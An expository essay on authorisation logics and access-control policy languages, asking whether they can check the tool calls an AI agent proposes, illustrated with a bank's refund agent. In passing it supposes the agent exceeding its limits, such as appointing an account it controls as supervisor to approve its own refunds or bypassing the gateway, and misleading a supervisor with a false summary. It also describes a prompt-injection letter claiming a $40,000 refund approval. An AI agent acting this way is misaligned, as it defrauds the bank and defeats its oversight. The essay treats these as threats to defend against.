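# Authorisation logics and whether access-control policy languages can govern the actions an AI agent proposes

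## Requests, policies and tool calls

Authorisation is the part of computer security that determines what a user or program may do. It comes after authentication, which establishes who the user or program is. A bank's computer first verifies that the person logging in is a particular clerk, then decides whether that clerk may open a particular customer's file. An authorisation logic is a formal system for the second step, with an exact language for stating rules and facts and exact rules for deriving an answer from them. *Logic in Access Control* (Abadi, 2003) surveys both the logical foundations and the languages in which people program security policies. Some of these systems contain an operator, *says*, that attributes a statement to someone without asserting that it is true. Others, such as Amazon's policy language Cedar, omit it and test conditions on each request. People built most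 of these systems to control access to resources such as files, accounts and services. Since 2025 companies have also placed such languages between AI agents and the software the agents operate, and it isn't obvious that the languages suit this new use.

A request has four parts. The *principal* is the user, program, cryptographic key or agent to which the system attributes the request. The *action* is the requested operation, and the *resource* is what it would act on, such as a file or an account. The *context* contains any other facts that bear on the decision, such as the time of day or the size of a payment. A *policy* is a set of rules that determines which requests to permit and which to deny.

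### The access matrix

An early model, and still the standard starting point, gets by with the first three parts. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described a table, the access matrix, whose rows stand for domains and whose columns stand for objects. A domain is a setting in which a running program has certain powers; on a shared computer, each user can count as one. Objects are the things to protect. Each cell holds a set of attributes such as "read" and "write". With two users and two files, the whole policy fits in four cells:

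| | ledger.txt | memo.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | owner, read, write | read |
| Tom | read | owner, read, write |

If A[p, r] is the set in the cell for principal p and resource r, the system permits action a exactly when a ∈ A[p, r]. Lampson's example of a file handler works this way. When a domain tries to read a file, the handler looks in the corresponding cell and refuses if "read" isn't there. So Tom can read ledger.txt but can't write to it. This assumes that Tom can't pass himself off as Asha. To prevent that, Lampson had the system, rather than the sender, attach the sender's identity to every message.

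Under Lampson's rules, the owner of an object can change the matrix by adding any attribute to any cell in that object's column, so Asha can give Tom "write" on ledger.txt. A domain that doesn't own the object can still pass on an attribute it holds if the attribute carries a mark called the copy flag. Without the flag, Lampson wrote, a domain could not stop an undebugged subordinate program from giving access away. Because most cells are empty, real systems usually store each column's entries with the object, as an access control list, or each row's entries with the domain, as capabilities, which work like unforgeable tickets, rather than storing the whole table.

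The condition a ∈ A[p, r] does not refer to times, amounts or earlier events, though people wanted such rules from early on. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the examples of a file that is open only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., a file that nobody can modify unless two users agree, and a salary file that reveals only salaries under $15,000. Their general remedy was to make the data accessible only through a program, which could apply any rule a programmer could code. Lampson had already suggested this approach in an exercise for the reader, which was to write a grading program that gives student programs at most three tries at the right answer. This works, but a rule in an arbitrary program is hard for anyone but its author to check. Policy languages can be seen as a compromise, since they can express more than the matrix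 but their rules are still regular enough for people to read and machines to analyse.

### The check that every request must pass

A policy protects a system only if some mechanism checks requests against it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of what the user behind it may do. The Air Force was concerned about malicious users who already had legitimate access to a shared machine and could run programs on it, so controlling who could log in would not stop them. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

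The report applied these requirements to a computer of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a form of reference monitoring. But the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check suspended. If the operating system is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had some 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several penetration exercises against it had succeeded.

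Saltzer and Schroeder called the "always invoked" requirement *complete mediation*, meaning that the system must check every access to every object. The system therefore needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request, and designers should be suspicious of shortcuts that reuse an earlier answer, because the authority behind it may have changed since. Saltzer and Schroeder also held that the system should refuse whatever no rule permits, because a mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a rule that denies it lets requests through and may go unnoticed for a long time. Cedar also refuses by default, according to *Understanding Cedar policies* from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division.

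The reference monitor can be divided into two components. The *policy engine* evaluates a request against the policies and returns permit or deny. The *enforcement point* holds the request until that answer arrives, then lets it proceed or drops it. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running AI agents, an operator attaches a policy engine to a gateway and, according to AWS, chooses whether to enforce the engine's answers or only log them. In logging mode, a call goes through even if the engine returns "deny". The components can also fail separately. If requests can bypass the enforcement point, even a flawless policy engine cannot stop them, and an enforcement point that catches every request will still carry out a bad policy.

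### Agents and tool calls

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't move money or open a file by itself. An AI *agent* is a language model together with software, often called a harness, that lets the model's output operate other programs. The harness gives the model the user's message and a description of each available tool, including its name and parameters. To use a tool, the model emits a *tool call*, which is structured text that names the tool and gives a value for each parameter. In an AWS test script for a refund tool, for example, the parameters are an order number, an amount of 750 and the reason "Defective product". The harness parses this text and either runs the corresponding function or forwards the call to a gateway that does. It then adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues, perhaps with another call.

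A tool call changes nothing outside the agent until the harness or gateway runs the function. Before then, it is only a *proposed action*, which an enforcement point can intercept between the model's output and the function's execution.

That position matters more for agents than for ordinary software. Programmers of a conventional distributed system fix in code which component calls which, whereas an agent assembles its sequence of calls while it runs, leaving less to inspect beforehand. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records, which it can process locally or send to a hosted service. Both routes may produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another party, and permission for one route need not cover the other. They also distinguish the availability of a tool from authorisation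 to use it. A harness may well offer an agent a tool that the agent should not use in a given case.

Many tools now reach agents through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server, a program that offers tools, describes them in a common format, and any harness that follows the protocol can read the descriptions and send calls back. Policy writers can take the names and parameters that a rule has to mention from these descriptions. The protocol also provides a natural place to enforce policy. In a tutorial from AWS, the gateway acts as the MCP server, so the harness sends its calls there and the policy engine evaluates them before any tool runs. AWS made this arrangement generally available in March 2026, and its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) stresses that the policies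 operate outside the agent's code. MCP has its own authorisation specification, but according to Zhou and Zhang it standardises authentication and coarse permissions, and finer limits on individual operations have to come from elsewhere.

A gateway achieves complete mediation only over the calls that go through it. If the agent also has a command line, or a password for the bank's database, it can bypass the policy engine. Zhou and Zhang point out that a single call that passes the check can also trigger effects across other tools, other agents and outside services.

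Agents can also be manipulated through what they read. The operator's instructions, the user's message and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the model as text. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone inserts text into this material that causes the agent to follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a customer might claim in a letter that a supervisor has approved a $40,000 refund and that the agent should issue it at once. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* attributes this weakness to language models' inability to reliably distinguish commands from data, and concludes that designers who want defence in depth must treat the model as an untrusted actor. This resembles Anderson's problem, with the agent in place of the user who has legitimate access and may turn hostile.

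A policy engine outside the model does not follow instructions in the letter, but it can still decide wrongly if it relies on the agent or the letter for the facts that a rule depends on. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a system that checks agents' tool calls against rules written in the proof language Lean. To avoid relying on such claims, the system does not count text in tool outputs as evidence. It uses a snapshot of the backend data and a journal of earlier events, so the letter's claim about a supervisor would not affect its decision.

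### A bank's service agent

A good test case comes from AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which describes a customer-service agent at a retail bank (Dogwood is another policy language, for rules that can refer to past events). Three of the agent's tools are enough to raise most of the difficulties:

| Tool call | What the tool does | What it returns |
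|---|---|---|
| verify_identity(account) | Runs an extra identity check on the caller | Whether the caller passed |
| request_approval(charge_id) | Asks a supervisor to approve a charge | Whether the supervisor approved |
| issue_refund(account, charge_id, amount) | Reverses a disputed charge | Whether the refund went through |

Suppose a customer disputes a $40 charge. The agent calls verify_identity with her account, gets a passing result, and then emits a call to issue_refund with her account, the charge identifier and the amount 40. The gateway presents this call to the policy engine as a request, with issue_refund as the action and the parameters in the context. In AWS's Cedar example for a similar refund tool, the resource is the gateway. The account that will receive the money appears only as one of the parameters.

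In an access matrix, the agent has a row, the issue_refund tool has a column, and the cell where they meet either contains "call" or doesn't. If it does, the matrix permits the customer's 40-dollar refund but would also permit one of 40,000 dollars. Otherwise, it permits neither. Giving each amount its own column would separate the two, but covering every whole-cent amount up to 40,000 dollars would take four million columns for each charge. A condition on the context can limit the amount in one line, as in one of AWS's sample rules, which sets a limit of 2,500 dollars per refund.

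An upper limit on the refund amount is not enough to decide whether a refund should be allowed. The parameters of issue_refund don't show whether the caller passed the identity check for this account, whether a supervisor's approval was for this charge or another one, or whether the agent refunded the same charge an hour ago.

### Three different questions

How much a computer can help with such rules depends first on whether the question it is given is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm always halts with the correct yes or no for every case. Even when no such algorithm exists, many individual cases may be easy to answer. Answering a decidable question can still take impractically long.

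*Request evaluation* determines whether one policy permits one request, such as whether the bank's policy permits this refund of 40 dollars, on this charge, now. The policy engine must do this every time the agent proposes a call.

*Policy analysis* considers every possible request. The bank's compliance team might want to know whether the policy would permit a 40,000-dollar refund under any combination of parameters, or whether a tidied-up rule permits exactly the same requests as the old one. Testing a few thousand sample requests may reveal a mistake, but it can't show that there are none unless the samples cover every case.

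The third question arises because permissions change. It is the *leakage question* of whether some sequence of permitted changes can give a principal a right it should not have. (The literature calls this the safety problem, which is unrelated to AI safety.) Saltzer and Schroeder put it as "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change who has access, whether O'Hara may change who may make that change, and so on. If the bank's agent could add names to the list of supervisors, it could appoint an account under its own control and have that account approve its refunds, and every step would be permitted.

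Product claims are easier to interpret when these questions are kept separate. AWS advertises "deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees" for AgentCore. Determinism is a property of request evaluation, meaning that the same request, with the same policies and data, always gets the same answer. No one can promise this of a language model's own judgement. Policy analysis addresses whether the policies allow the 40,000-dollar refund, while the leakage question is who could change the policies to allow it.

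## Logics of who said what and who may speak for whom

Lampson's safeguard against impersonation was to have the system label each message with its sender, which is harder to do over a network than on a single shared computer. When the bank's gateway receives a digitally signed message, a valid signature shows only that the signer held a particular cryptographic key. Whether the message counts as a supervisor's approval of a refund depends on whose key it is, what she may approve, and whether she has let anyone else act for her. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) presents a logic for this kind of reasoning, built around two questions, "who is speaking?" and "who is trusted?" Later authorisation logics kept the *says* operator but often changed its axioms, sometimes with surprising consequences.

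### Says, speaks for and controls

The formula *A says s* attributes the statement s to A without asserting that s is true. A is often a key. If a message containing s carries a valid signature from key K, then *K says s*. Because keys count as principals, the same notation covers both the message that arrived and the person who presumably sent it.

*A speaks for B* means that whatever A says, B says too. For example, a supervisor's key speaks for the supervisor. Abadi and colleagues write this as A ⇒ B and describe A as at least as powerful as B. In their treatment of groups, each member speaks for the group, so if the bank trusts the group on some statement, it trusts each member on it. This is the right result, although it sounds odd to call a member at least as powerful as the group.

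*A controls s* is shorthand for (A says s) → s, where → means "if … then". It expresses trust in A about s. An access control list for s is a list of such formulas, one for each principal the server trusts about s.

The logic includes ordinary propositional logic and the usual rule for using an implication, which allows anyone who has s and s → t to conclude t. Its main axioms about principals are these:

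| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| If s is a theorem, then A says s | Every principal says whatever logic alone can prove |
| (A says (s → t)) → ((A says s) → (A says t)) | A also says what follows from A's statements |
| (A speaks for B) → ((A says s) → (B says s)) | B says whatever A says, if A speaks for B |
| ((A ∧ B) says s) ↔ ((A says s) ∧ (B says s)) | A and B say s jointly exactly when each says it |
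| ((B quoting A) says s) ↔ (B says (A says s)) | B quotes A as saying s exactly when B says that A says s |

Suppose now that Maria is a supervisor at the bank, K is her key, and r is the statement "the $40 refund on charge 7731 is approved". The gateway can derive r as follows:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K speaks for Maria | Assumption about the key |
| 2 | (Maria says r) → r | Assumption that Maria controls r |
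| 3 | K says r | The signed message |
| 4 | (K speaks for Maria) → ((K says r) → (Maria says r)) | Third axiom in the table above |
| 5 | (K says r) → (Maria says r) | From 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Maria says r | From 3 and 5 |
| 7 | r | From 2 and 6 |

Line 1 usually needs its own proof. In the protocols that Abadi and colleagues analyse, a certification authority signs a statement that K speaks for Maria, and the server trusts the authority on such statements, so the same steps yield line 1. But the server must also know which key belongs to the authority, and the chain has to end in a key that someone installed by hand.

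The calculus also can't show that the message behind line 3 is recent, because it doesn't deal with timestamps or lifetimes. If someone records Maria's signed approval and sends it again next week, K still says r and the derivation is still valid. Abadi and colleagues leave checking timestamps and sequence numbers to the underlying protocol.

Separating *speaks for* from *controls* makes it possible to trust a principal on some statements and not others. Abadi's *Calculi for Access Control* gives an example about deleting two files that carries over to refunds. Suppose K signs "r and t", where t is the statement that the customer's credit limit is now $50,000, and Maria controls r but not t. "r and t" implies r by logic alone, so by the first two axioms K says r, and r follows as before. Maria also says t, but t doesn't follow, because the bank doesn't trust her on credit limits.

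### Cosigners, quotations and roles

Some approvals should require two people. If the bank's list for a large refund contains only Maria ∧ Omar, both must say that the refund is approved, though they needn't consult each other or say it at the same time. To require any two supervisors, Abadi and colleagues suggest adding variables to access control lists, so that an entry can match any x and y who are different members of the supervisors' group G. Writing the group's name twice wouldn't work, because the calculus treats G ∧ G as the same principal as G.

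Quoting is useful for the forged letter described earlier, in which a customer claims that Maria, a supervisor, has approved a $40,000 refund. If the system correctly attributes the letter to the customer, it records "customer says (Maria says r′)", where r′ is the approval of the larger refund. The axioms don't allow it to derive "Maria says r′" from this. The refund gets through only if the bank's list for r′ includes the customer quoting Maria, and it would be foolish to include that. This protection fails if the software attributes the letter's text to Maria before the logic is applied.

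*B for A* is stronger than quoting because it also requires that A has delegated to B. It lets a server take both identities into account, whereas under a plain "B speaks for A" every statement B makes counts as A's, and the server may not know that B is involved. In one example, a file server refuses to let a known malicious workstation read a user's files, even though the user has logged on there. In another, the server lets a trusted machine read files that the user may only execute, since the machine won't show them to the user. An AI agent that works for customers seems to need the same treatment, because the bank may want to grant "agent for customer" fewer rights than it grants the customer in person.

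Abadi and colleagues define the *for* operator using operators they already have and a fictional principal D that certifies delegations. A delegates to B by declaring that whenever B quotes A as saying something, D quotes A as saying it too. *B for A* is then short for (B ∧ D) quoting A. No computer has to act as D, and they remark that it is perhaps better if none does, since then nobody can attack it.

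Roles let a principal give up power. An administrator can work as an ordinary user most of the time to avoid serious mistakes, and a machine can take on a weak role before it runs untrusted software. *A as R* is defined as A quoting R. A speaks for (A as R) but not the other way round, so a program that holds only the weaker identity can't regain the stronger one by itself. A role's permissions depend entirely on the access control lists that mention it, so calling an agent's role "refund-clerk" doesn't limit the agent if one of those lists gives the role broad access to the bank's systems.

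### Who may appoint a delegate

It seems natural that people should decide who speaks for them. The *hand-off axiom* makes this a law:

(B says (A speaks for B)) → (A speaks for B)

Abadi and colleagues considered the axiom but preferred to assume hand-off case by case, because when B is a group, the axiom would let any member add new members. For example, if Maria speaks for the supervisors and says that the agent speaks for them too, then the supervisors say so, and by the axiom the agent does speak for them.

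Garg and Abadi, in *A Modal Deconstruction of Access Control Logics*, include the axiom in one of their logics. In their example, an administrator trusts Bob to decide whether to delete a file, Bob says that Alice speaks for him, and Alice says to delete it. Together these imply that the file should be deleted. This is convenient, but it also lets Alice speak for Bob on everything else. Garg and Pfenning (2006), in *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic*, regard such general delegation as a security risk because it extends to matters the delegating principal may not know about. They would have Maria delegate only on a particular kind of statement, with something like "Maria says that if Omar says a refund is approved, it is approved". This seems the better default for agents, since Omar can then approve refunds on Maria's authority but can't, say, appoint a supervisor.

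### How one extra axiom goes wrong

Another tempting axiom is s → (A says s), often called *unit*, which makes every principal say every true statement. The first axiom in the table is much weaker, since it applies only to what logic alone can prove. Unit looks strange if *says* means that someone sent a message, but it does useful work. Consider a version of an example from Garg and Abadi:

1. (bank says r) → r
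2. bank says ((Maria says r) → r)
3. Maria says r

We should be able to derive r, because the bank has final authority over r and has delegated that decision to Maria, who approves. But to apply line 2 inside the bank's statements we need "bank says (Maria says r)", and we have only line 3. Unit lets us derive the missing statement from line 3.

In classical logic, though, unit has a bad consequence. Let A be any principal and t any statement, and suppose that A says s.

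1. Either s or not-s. Classical logic asserts this of every statement.
2. If not-s, then A says not-s, by unit.
3. Logic alone proves that s and not-s together imply t, so A says that they do.
4. In that case A says s, says not-s, and says that the two together imply t. Therefore A says t.
5. So either s is true, or A says t.

Since t was arbitrary, "A says s" implies that either s is true or A says everything, so the logic treats a principal that makes one false statement as making every statement.

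This can lead the gateway to wrongly permit an action even when it has no proof of not-s, as is usually the case. Suppose the bank lets a dispute be closed if the caller has passed the identity check, or if the agent says that the customer has withdrawn the dispute. The agent says only that the caller passed, and the bank doesn't accept the agent's word on that. By the argument above, either the caller did pass or the agent says everything, including that the customer has withdrawn the dispute. Either one permits closing the dispute, so classical logic proves that it may be closed, even though nobody has shown that the caller passed and the agent never mentioned a withdrawal.

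The 1993 calculus is classical but doesn't have unit, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. However, a similar formula holds throughout its mathematical model. The model assigns each principal a set of links between possible worlds, and A says s at a world if s holds in every world that A's links reach from there. Whether A speaks for B is the same in every world. So if C says that A speaks for B, then either A does speak for B or C has no links from that world and says everything, including falsehood. Abadi and colleagues note that this formula can't be proved from their axioms.

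### Constructive logic

*Constructive* logics don't assume "either s or not-s". Proving "s or t" in them requires proving s or proving t. This removes step 1 of the argument, and the rest fails without it, because knowing only that A says s is not enough to prove s or to prove that A says t. Garg and Pfenning, who credit the observation about classical logic to Abadi's 2003 survey, designed their logic so that the evidence in a proof would be as direct as possible.

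Proofs have a practical use in *proof-carrying authorisation*, where whoever wants access supplies a proof and the resource's guard only checks it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Grey, a system of this kind in which phones replaced door keys. In an example from Abadi, Jon wants to open a door, so his phone must prove "Mike says that the door should open". It can't complete the proof alone, so it contacts Mike's phone, which supplies the statement that Jon speaks for a student of Mike's.

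Garg and Pfenning define *says* by rules for proving and using it. Three ideas are enough to follow the logic:

- Anyone who can prove s can prove that K affirms s, for any principal K. This is unit again.
- "K says s" is a formula that holds when K affirms s. The separate word "affirms" marks the point in a proof where the reasoning is on K's behalf.
- Given "K says s", a proof may assume that s is true, but only while it is trying to show that K affirms something.

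Under the last rule, a proof of what Maria affirms can assume that Maria's statements are true, but not that Omar's are, unless the policy has a rule that connects them. As a result, "K says s" doesn't imply s, and one principal's statement doesn't imply another's. Even if K says something contradictory, no contradiction follows outside K's own statements, so a single confused principal can't give everyone access to everything.

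One false statement can still spread. If the policy proves not-s and A says s, then A also says not-s (by unit), and so A again says everything. Constructive logic therefore blocks the inference only when nobody has evidence against s. Garg and Pfenning advise against negation in policies anyway, because proving that something is not the case may require checking every fact in the system, including those on remote machines, and a system that overlooks one could grant access by accident.

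*Says* also changes its meaning once every principal says every truth. "Omar says r" might hold because Omar signed something, or because r follows from other people's statements, so the formula can't serve as a record of who approved what. The Dependency Core Calculus, a related system, began as a tool for program analysis, and Abadi reads it as a constructive logic for access control. It proves both unit and hand-off, "apparently without annoying consequences", in his words. It also proves that if A says that B says s, then B says that A says s. For the forged letter, this turns "the customer says that Maria says the refund is approved" into "Maria says that the customer says the refund is approved". That doesn't approve the refund, but it attributes to Maria a statement she didn't make. Garg and Pfenning's rules don't allow the swap.

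### What unrelated principals cannot affect

A bank may want a guarantee that certain principals can't influence certain decisions, whatever they say. Garg and Pfenning prove two theorems of this kind, which they call *non-interference* properties.

The simpler theorem covers principals that the policy doesn't mention. Suppose K appears in neither the policy nor the conclusion, and the policy contains no usable rule about all principals. Then adding "K says s" to the policy, for any s, doesn't change whether the conclusion is provable. The proof relies on *cut elimination*, a property of the logic which ensures that any provable conclusion has a proof built only from pieces of the policy and the conclusion. Such a proof can use "K says s" only while showing that K affirms something, and no such step comes up when K is absent from those pieces. The condition about all principals is needed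 because a rule such as "if any principal says the caller passed the check, then the caller passed" covers K without naming it.

The other theorem handles principals that the policy does mention, which is the more realistic case for an agent. Garg and Pfenning's example concerns four hospitals, Ka, Kb, Kc and Kd. Ka lets a person read a patient's records if it believes that the person is the patient's physician. It believes any hospital it recognises about who is whose physician, and it recognises a new hospital if two that it already recognises vouch for the new one. Ka recognises Kc and Kd, they vouch for Kb, and Kb says that Alice is Peter's physician, so Alice may read Peter's records at Ka. If Kb instead says that Alice may read Peter's records, the statement has no effect at Ka, because Ka accepts statements from other hospitals only about who is whose physician and who is a hospital.

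To establish this in general, Garg and Pfenning trace what they call *affirmation flow*. For each rule in the policy, they record which kinds of statement by which principals could lead to which others. If no chain of these links runs from a statement to a conclusion, the statement can't affect the conclusion. An algorithm can always determine whether such a chain exists.

The bank could use this to check that nothing the agent says about case notes affects whether a refund is approved. If the analysis finds no chain from one kind of statement to the other, the first can't influence the second. But it may also find chains where there is no influence, because it tracks only the kind of statement and ignores the parameters. For example, if the bank trusts the agent to approve refunds of up to $10, the analysis finds a link from the agent's approvals to the bank's, so it can't show that the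 agent has no influence over a refund of $40,000.

Neither theorem covers persuasion. If the agent writes Maria a misleading summary and she signs the approval, the proof contains only her statement, and the agent has changed the outcome without interfering in the logical sense. Abadi makes the broader point in his slides that access control, even when it rests on logic, typically gives no end-to-end guarantees about properties such as where information flows.

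### Credentials that run out

In all the logics so far, a proof can use the same assumption as often as it likes. This is right for "Maria is a supervisor" but wrong for "Maria approved one refund of $40", because after the gateway has accepted that approval, the same seven-line proof still justifies any number of further refunds.

*Linear logic* treats assumptions as resources that a proof uses up. *A Framework for Linear Authorization Logics*, by Nigam, describes a linear authorisation logic that Garg and colleagues published in 2006. The logic keeps *says* and adds two operators, *K knows s* for information that a proof may use repeatedly or ignore, and *K has s* for a consumable resource. Nigam gives two examples of policies that need such a logic: a principal may enter a room at most once, and nobody may withdraw more money than their account contains.

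Two connectives do most of the work. F ⊗ G means having both F and G at once, and F ⊸ G means that F can be used up to get G. Adapting one of Nigam's rules to the bank gives a policy with two steps:

1. bank knows supervisor(Maria) ⊗ Maria says (agent has approval(7731, 40)) ⊸ agent has approval(7731, 40)
2. agent has approval(7731, 40) ⊸ refund(7731, 40)

The first rule gives the agent an approval when a supervisor makes the statement, and the second lets the agent use up that approval to make a refund. Suppose the agent has one approval and tries to make two refunds, refund(7731, 40) ⊗ refund(7731, 40). To prove F ⊗ G in linear logic, we must divide the available resources into two groups and prove F from one and G from the other. The approval can go into only one group, and nothing in the other yields a refund, so there is no proof. In ordinary logic, both halves of the proof could use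 the same approval.

Maria's signed statement must also be single-use, or the agent could apply the first rule to it repeatedly and collect unlimited approvals. The logic prevents this by allowing only what someone *knows* to be copied freely.

Actual credentials are harder to control than symbols on paper. A signed approval is a file that anyone can copy, so some part of the system has to record that it has been used. If two gateways receive copies at the same moment, each could find a valid proof. And if the payment fails after the gateway has marked the approval as used, the customer gets no refund and the agent has no approval left to retry with. Looking ahead to consumable credentials, Garg and Pfenning expected the logical reasoning to be manageable and the enforcement mechanism to be the hard part, and I think the bank's case supports that.

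### What s can be

None of these logics requires s to be about access to a resource. Abadi and colleagues note that s may work as a command (a file should be deleted) or as an ordinary statement (someone's public key is K). In their account of deciding requests, they treat s as an "uninterpreted proposition symbol". So s can be "issue_refund with account 552, charge 7731 and amount 40", and the derivation of Maria's approval would work the same way.

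With bare symbols this is possible but clumsy, because each combination of account, charge and amount needs its own symbol and its own access control list, much like the four million columns in the access matrix. The variables that Abadi and colleagues proposed don't help, since they stand for parts of the requesting principal. Garg and Pfenning's logic has predicates with parameters and can quantify over them (at the cost of making provability undecidable in general). The bank can then write one rule for all refunds:

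for every charge c and amount a, (Maria says approved(c, a)) → may_refund(c, a)

Because the charge c and the amount a appear on both sides of the rule, Maria's approval of $40 on charge 7731 doesn't support a refund of $400, or a refund on charge 7732. A plain upper limit on the amount wouldn't be enough to make that distinction. If an authorisation policy can't express a condition on an operation's parameters, the limitation comes from the particular policy language or the facts the system supplies to it, not from the idea of an authorisation logic.

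The logic is general because it ignores what s means. If the bank had listed Maria as controlling the statement "transfer the reserves to a stranger", the same seven lines would derive that statement from her signature. The logic can establish that she had the authority to approve something, but not that approving it was wise.

The effect of "Maria controls s" also depends on what kind of statement s is. When Maria says that a refund is approved, her statement makes it approved, provided that the bank gave her that power. But whether the caller is the account holder is a fact that she can only report. Using "Maria controls s" for such a statement assumes that she is accurate, and if she is mistaken, the logic will derive a falsehood by a valid proof. Statements about an action's consequences are also reports of this kind. If the refund tool also emails the customer's account history to an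 outside contractor, the formula may_refund(7731, 40) doesn't change. For the policy to take the email into account, someone has to write a rule that mentions it, and a principal the bank has reason to trust has to say that it will happen.

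## Deciding a single request

The quantifiers that let the bank write a single rule for all refunds also make Garg and Pfenning's logic undecidable, and a gateway can't keep a customer waiting for a search that may never end. Designers either restrict the language so that a program can always find the answer, or keep a rich language and leave the search to whoever makes the request.

### Reasoning about principals alone

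Abadi and colleagues report that their 1993 calculus of principals, used to work out who speaks for whom, is undecidable even without quantifiers. A program can confirm any valid formula by listing the valid formulas until it appears, but it may run forever on an invalid one. The difficulty shows up in quoting, where a chain such as "C quoting B quoting A" behaves like a string of letters, and an assumption that two chains are equal behaves like a rule for rewriting one string as another. No algorithm can determine, for every set of such rules, whether one string can become another.

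Access decisions need less than this. Given the requester's identity, some assumptions about group membership and a list of trusted principals, the server has to determine whether the requester speaks for someone on the list. This question is decidable if every assumption has a single name on its right-hand side, as in "B quoting A speaks for G". With joint principals (A ∧ B) but no quoting, the server can answer it by chaining simple if-then rules. With quoting but no joint principals, the problem is the same as checking whether a line of code fits a grammar, as a compiler does. Both cases are tractable, but combining joint principals with quoting requires exponential time, according to a proof that Abadi and colleagues only sketch. They feared that their algorithms would be too slow even though they expected the expressions to be small.

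Abadi and colleagues therefore restricted the problem further. Group memberships may link only one name to another, and quoting may appear only inside *for* and *as*. The server can then compare the requester with each entry on the list position by position. Suppose "(agent as refund-clerk) for customer-552" asks for a refund, and the list contains "(service-agents as refund-clerk) for customers". Both chains have two positions, the agent belongs to service-agents, the customer belongs to customers, and the entry includes the role the agent has adopted, so the server grants the request. They proved that this procedure agrees exactly with their possible-worlds model and, judging by the speed of a prototype, thought it might be practical.

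The constructive logics are easier to decide. Garg and Abadi translate three of them into S4, a well-studied classical logic with an operator □ that can be read as "in all possible worlds". They treat each principal A as a statement, informally "A is unhappy", and translate "A says s" as □(A ∨ s), which means that s holds in every world where A is happy. "A speaks for B" becomes □(A → B). A formula is provable in the original logic exactly when its translation is provable in S4, and a procedure can decide provability in S4 using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. The same bound therefore holds for all three logics: the basic logic with *says*, its extension with *speaks for*, and a version with "and", "or" and "not" on principals.

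A procedure that needs only polynomial memory can still take exponential time. Garg and Abadi point out that we can't expect a better bound, since plain constructive logic is already as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory. Their results don't cover quoting or *for*, so they don't contradict the undecidability of the 1993 calculus. Defining "A speaks for B" directly, as "for every statement X, if A says X then B says X", requires a logic that quantifies over statements, and that logic is undecidable. Garg and Abadi proved that their axioms for *speaks for* have the same consequences as this definition, so a system can include the operator without using the undecidable logic.

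### Rules with variables

All of these results treat "refund $40 on charge 7731" as one indivisible symbol. Halpern and Weissman's *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies* shows how much harder variables make the decision. Each policy has the form "for all x₁, …, xₘ, if f, then t may do t′" (or "may not do"), where f is any formula of first-order logic. The facts about the world form a separate set, called the environment. The system permits an action if the environment and the policies together imply the permission.

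A single policy is enough to make this undecidable. Let f be any first-order formula that doesn't mention permissions, let the environment be empty, and let the policy be "if f, then the agent may issue the refund". This policy implies that the agent may issue the refund exactly when f is true under every interpretation. (If f is false under some interpretation, the policy holds there even without the permission.) An engine that always answered correctly could therefore decide whether any first-order formula is valid, which no algorithm can do.

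Policies that people write in practice are much simpler than an arbitrary f, and Halpern and Weissman found that "for all" was the only quantifier they needed for the ones they collected. But the question is still undecidable for policies with two universally quantified variables and a single one-argument function in the condition. This matters because functions are a natural way to write parameterised actions, such as refund(c, a). Without functions the question is decidable, but every known algorithm takes at least exponential time in the worst case.

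They get a fast procedure by imposing four conditions:

- The environment contains only individual facts, such as "Alice is a student".
- The policies don't interact. No conclusion serves as a condition elsewhere, no two policies have opposite conditions, and none forbids what another permits.
- Neither the policies nor the environment mention equality.
- Every variable in a policy also appears in its permission.

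Deciding a request then takes O((|E| + |P||q|) log |E|) time, where |E|, |P| and |q| are the lengths of the environment, the policies and the requested permission. This is not much more than proportional to the amount of data. Functions are allowed again.

The second condition lets the engine test one policy at a time. Halpern and Weissman show why it matters with two policies, "Alice may cry if she is happy" and "Alice may cry if she is not happy". If nobody knows her mood, neither policy alone permits her to cry, but in classical logic the two together do, so an engine that tested them separately would wrongly refuse.

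Their language Lithium relaxes the conditions by allowing general rules in the environment, some use of equality, and at most one interacting part per rule. They judged it expressive enough for the policies they gathered from libraries and for substantial parts of US rules on medical privacy and Social Security, sometimes after rewriting. Lithium also distinguishes actions that a policy forbids from actions it doesn't mention, which they say most variants of Datalog can't do. A gateway that refuses by default, though, would refuse both.

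Lithium excludes rules such as "if x may play, and y is x's boss, then y may play". Permission is both a condition and the conclusion of this rule, so Halpern and Weissman's method of combining rules can generate infinitely many new ones, for Alice's boss, her boss's boss and so on. This seriously limits Lithium's use for authorisation, because delegation rules also derive one permission from another.

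### Letting the requester find the proof

*Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) introduced the approach that Grey later used to open doors, in which the requester supplies the proof. This let Appel and Felten keep an undecidable logic, because the server no longer has to search for a proof, which may require trying many combinations of rules. The server only has to check that each step follows from earlier ones.

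In their example, Alice wants to read the file foo on Bob's server. Bob trusts a certification authority, Charlie, whose key he knows, and his policy is that Alice controls "read foo". Alice sends a proof along with her signed request and a certificate, signed with Charlie's key, that binds her key to her name. Bob's server verifies the two signatures, then checks the proof, whose steps are much like those that led from Maria's key to her approval.

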